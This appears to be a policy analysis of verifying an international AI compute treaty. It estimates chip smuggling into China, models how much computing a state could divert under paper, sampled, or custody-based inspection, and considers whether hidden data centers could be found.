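Inspectors will never explain every small gap in a chip register, so treaty members would want to know how much computing power could be diverted in total. No chip inspectorate exists to supply figures, so the closest evidence is the smuggling of American chips into China, which happened under much weaker accounting than a treaty would have.

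### Chips smuggled into China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Some of the evidence comes from chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI added up the allegations in indictments and news reports and got about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Super Micro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000), make up 89% of that total, and neither has been tested at trial. Epoch AI allowed for the chance that some allegations are false or exaggerated, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling.

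The estimate depends heavily on what share of smuggling is assumed to have been detected. Epoch AI assumed that journalists and investigators had detected about 25%, so it counted each known smuggled chip as four. It also allowed for rates from 10%, where each known chip counts as ten, to 80%. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips, so the 25% comes partly from studies of tax evasion.

The rest of the evidence comes from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (roughly 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the supply chain evidence. The agreement is only partly reassuring, because both ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway, and the two estimates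 share some of the same cases.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. The true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI converts the CNAS median to about 103,000 H100-equivalents. Its own estimates are 159,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025. The CNAS and Epoch AI estimates aren't independent, since Epoch AI borrowed much of its market model from CNAS.

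CNAS also simulated a route that resembles diversion from a declared data center, in which cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia buy chips openly, keep some and send the rest to China. CNAS assumed that one to ten companies did this, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. Multiplying the low ends gives 4,000 diverted chips a year and the high ends 990,000, so the simulation doesn't narrow the estimate much.

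CNAS guessed that a company diverting chips might have to keep up to half of them, because a company that diverted nearly all of them would use suspiciously little power, request few repairs and have hardly any customers. Treaty inspectors would look for the same signs.

Documented shipments are far smaller than the large estimates of smuggling. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. That is the price of roughly 430 H100s. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, but the gap shows how much the large estimates depend on a few big cases and on assumptions about undetected shipments.

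### Why a treaty might leak less, or more

Export controls have no resident inspectors at data centers. According to CNAS, one American export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and the US export control agency spent $55 million on enforcement in 2024. CNAS estimates that smugglers could spend more than fifteen times as much.

CNAS retells a case in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the company set up a shell company and rented space in a Malaysian data center, so that any Nvidia staff who came to inspect would find the chips in place. Some weeks later the chips went to China. An inspector who had the serial numbers and came back at random times would have had a good chance of finding the chips gone.

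A treaty would probably leak less computing power than export controls do if its inspectors faced the same smugglers, but they would face states, which control their own police and customs officers. Reporters found more than 70 distributors on Chinese online marketplaces because smugglers have to find buyers, and a government supplying its own laboratory would not need to advertise.

These differences have opposite effects, and it's hard to say which effect is larger. Smuggling is still a useful rough guide to what happens when accounting consists mostly of paperwork. Epoch AI's smuggling figure for 2025 is about 2.4% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of that year.

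### Chips that nobody declares

Smuggled chips may also be missing from the opening declaration. By Epoch AI's figures, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 660,000 of them smuggled. If China joined a treaty and declared only the other 1.34 million, an audit of the declared chips would find no discrepancy. Chips that arrived through shell companies have poor records, so other states would struggle to prove that any particular chip had been left out. The owners might also fear American sanctions if they admitted having smuggled chips. An amnesty for past smuggling would remove that fear and might help inspectors more than years of counting chips.

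Koopmanschap and Barten studied the same problem worldwide using Epoch AI's ownership data, and could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. The paper calls them chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count of H100-equivalents, so that is probably the unit. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for.

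They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but the bound holds only if every known owner declares everything. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. In its catalogue of large data centers, Epoch AI had located only 15% of the 20.2 million. That total is also an estimate, and if it were 5% too low, another million chips would be missing from the calculation.

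A state could also hide chips before signing a treaty. A comment under the AI Futures Project's *additional research for plan a* (2026) quotes the group's estimate for a well-run Chinese effort begun a year before a deal with the United States. The group was 80% confident that China could secure between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. For a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, that is 20,000 to 280,000. The group's median for the secret project was 1.5 million, before allowing for detection, but its scenario is set in a future with far more chips.

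A treaty that listed only AI chips would, by design, leave gaming GPUs out of the declaration. Baker and colleagues point out that 100 high-end gaming GPUs have about the same computing power as 33 H100s. At that ratio, matching 10,000 H100s would take some 30,000 gaming GPUs.

None of this undeclared stock counts as diversion. It is largest on the day the treaty begins and, if the treaty controls new production, shrinks as chips fail or inspectors find them, whereas diversion starts at zero and can grow every year. A model of diversion should therefore leave out the undeclared million.

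### A state that declares two million

Suppose a state honestly declares 2 million H100s, about as much computing power as China had at the end of 2025, then diverts as many as it can in one year. The table lists the assumptions. Several are guesses, and changing them changes the answer.

| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that really fail | 2% a year | Same rate as in earlier examples |
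| Extra failures claimed | 1% a year | Plausible, since failure rates at Meta's two clusters differed threefold |
| Stolen loads claimed | 4 loads of 1,000 chips | The most that wouldn't raise an alarm at the American theft rate |
| Working chips retired for destruction | 5% a year | Guess |
| False destruction certificates | 10% of those issued | Guess |
| Chips replaced by dummies if nobody tests them | 1% | Guess |
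| Random checks | 1,000 a year, never fooled | About one inspector's yearly work |
| Keys the state can extract | 5 a day | Guess: five laboratories, one chip a day each |
| Thefts claimed when inspectors escort large loads | 200 chips a year | Guess |

The state faces one of three inspection regimes. Under paper records, inspectors read registers and certificates but never test a chip. Under sampled inspection, they also test 1,000 chips chosen at random from the register. Under custody and attestation, every chip that leaves the register must pass through the inspectorate's custody unless the state reports it stolen, and every working chip must regularly sign a challenge. Inspectors also test 1,000 returned chips and 1,000 chips in the racks.

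| How the state diverts chips | Paper records | Sampled inspection | Custody and attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports them as failed | 20,000 | 20,000 | 90 |
| Reports them as stolen | 4,000 | 4,000 | 200 |
| Reports them as destroyed | 10,000 | 10,000 | 230 |
| Leaves dummies in the racks | 20,000 | 4,600 | 1,800 |
| **Total in the first year** | **54,000** | **38,600** | **2,320** |
| Share of declared stock | 2.7% | 1.9% | 0.12% |

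A state could divert more than the first column shows. If nobody ever tests a chip and records are the only check, it could empty half its racks. The 54,000 figure is for a fairly cautious state. As a percentage, it is close to the 2.4% that Epoch AI's smuggling figure implies for 2025, but the guesses behind it could easily have been higher or lower, so the match confirms very little.

In the second column, random checks limit the number of dummy chips. By the usual sampling formula, 1,000 reliable checks have a 90% chance of finding at least one dummy if about 4,600 of 2 million chips are dummies. A state that wants more than a 10% chance of escaping detection has to use fewer.

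The checks don't affect the other three routes, because written-off chips are no longer on the register. Ten times as many checks would cut the number of dummies to 460 but reduce the total by only about 11%.

In the third column, the state has to hand over a physical object for each chip it calls dead or retired. The inspectorate would receive about 140,000 units a year from honest failures and retirements. If it checked 1,000 of them, the state could include about 320 fakes before its chance of being caught reached 90%. The dummies in the racks now need working keys, so the speed of the state's laboratories limits their number.

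Each of these limits covers one route on its own. Under custody and attestation, a state that used all the fakes and dummies in the table would have about a 96% chance of being caught, so 2,320 is a high estimate.

### The assumption that matters most

Claimed failures are the largest item under sampled inspection, at just over half of the 38,600. But the total is even more sensitive to how many destruction certificates the state is willing to falsify. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

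| Assumption changed | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|
| Extra failures claimed: none, or 2% a year | 18,600 | 58,600 |
| False certificates: 1%, or 50% | 29,600 | 78,600 |
| Stolen loads claimed: none, or eight | 34,600 | 42,600 |
| Random checks: 10,000, or 500 | 34,500 | 43,200 |

There is some evidence about failure rates but almost none about how many certificates a state would falsify. Morgan Stanley's experience suggests that a large number of worthless certificates can go unnoticed. Better data on failures would therefore not reduce the biggest uncertainty, which is the extent of falsification.

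Both routes work only if the state can take a chip off the list without showing it to anyone. Requiring operators to keep failed boards in a sealed cage would help a lot, even if inspectors looked at only a few. The state in the example claims 60,000 failures a year, of which 20,000 are false. If inspectors asked for six of the failed boards at random, they would have a 91% chance of picking at least one that the state couldn't produce, which makes this check far more useful than six more tests in the racks.

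With custody in place, the attestation keys become the weak point. Dummies with extracted keys account for 1,800 of the 2,320 diverted chips. If a design flaw let the state copy keys as fast as it liked, only the random checks would limit the number of dummies, which would rise to 4,600 and bring the total to about 5,100. The model also leaves out losses small enough to pass for clerical errors. At 100 chips a month, these would add 1,200 a year, which hardly changes the first two columns but raises the third by about half.

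### What the missing chips could compute

At 40% utilization, each H100 performs about 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> training operations a year, by the conversion used for the significant quantity. The table assumes that the state has already collected the first year's chips and runs them all for a full year.

| Regime | Chips from the first year | Operations a year | GPT-4-scale runs a year | Chips after ten years |
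|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper records | 54,000 | 6.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 34 | 360,000 |
| Sampled inspection | 38,600 | 4.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 24 | 340,000 |
| Custody and attestation | 2,320 | 2.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.5 | 2,800 |

If the treaty prohibits training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the chips that escape sampled inspection in one year could complete a prohibited run in about 75 days, while those that escape custody would need nearly three and a half years. So custody makes a real difference under that limit if inspectors can find the hidden site within a few years.

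The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which 2,320 H100s would reach in less than two weeks. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which the same chips could do in 50 days. Accounting alone can't enforce this limit, even under the strictest of the three regimes.

Chips diverted through false reports accumulate from year to year, as the last column shows, because inspectors never recheck a chip that has left the list. Under sampled inspection, the state gains 34,000 chips this way every year. The ten-year figures assume that the state can replace the chips it writes off, so its declared stock stays at 2 million.

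Dummies don't accumulate in the same way, because each one could be caught in a new sample every year. With 1,000 checks a year for ten years, the state could keep only about 460 dummies in the racks before its chance of being caught reached 90%. At the same risk, it could hand over only about 320 fake boards under custody in the whole decade. Most of the 2,800 chips in the bottom row come from small claimed thefts.

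The undeclared stock is much larger than most of these figures. If a state left 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents off its opening declaration, that would be 17 times what it could divert in a year under sampled inspection, and more than 280 times what it could divert in a year under custody. Treaty members could spend heavily on custody of dead chips and still miss most of the computing power hidden when the treaty took effect. But only diversion would keep adding to the hidden stock. Under sampled inspection, false reports would add another 660,000 H100-equivalents in about twenty years.

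### Whether anyone would find the hidden site

Chips diverted from declared stocks still need a building, electricity and staff. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centers are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. If a state does try, they can't rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

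| Chips on one site | Which regime lets this many escape | Chance of finding the site by other means |
|---|---|---|
| 2,320 | Custody, one year | Poor |
| 38,600 to 54,000 | Sampled inspection or paper records, one year | Good if the state makes no effort to hide it, uncertain otherwise |
| 100,000 | Sampled inspection or paper records, by the third year | Fairly good, even with concealment |

A site with 2,320 H100s would draw a little over 2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, of which only 335 to 1,325 draw more than 10 megawatts. A data center that draws about 1 megawatt has rooftop cooling units that look like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket, so satellite images wouldn't help much in finding the site.

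Larger covert sites can also be hard to distinguish from legitimate businesses using electricity records alone. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, and a hidden 40-megawatt cluster could pass for one of them.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) studied whether a state could hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Supplying the 150 to 200 megawatts and cooling the chips looked feasible. Maintenance was much harder, because large training runs stop often and common repairs require someone to unplug a network connector or clean a fibre by hand. They think a state would more likely choose an underground site, or one that looks like an ordinary industrial plant.

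A state could split the 38,600 chips into eight clusters of about 5,000 instead of putting them all in one place. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of that size. They also note that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year as the year before. If that continues, 10 megawatts will power about four times as much computing in three years. A state that diverted the newest chips could then fit the equivalent of 40,000 H100s into a site at the edge of what the satellite study could detect.

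The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, has published a more optimistic paper, *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*. The paper concludes that several detection methods together make it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep a distributed training operation secret. This is compatible with Scher and Thiergart's view because one building is easier to hide than eight buildings, the network between them and everyone who works there.

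Detecting a diversion after the fact still takes time. If investigators started with one suspicious building, the state could finish its 75-day run before they found the other seven.
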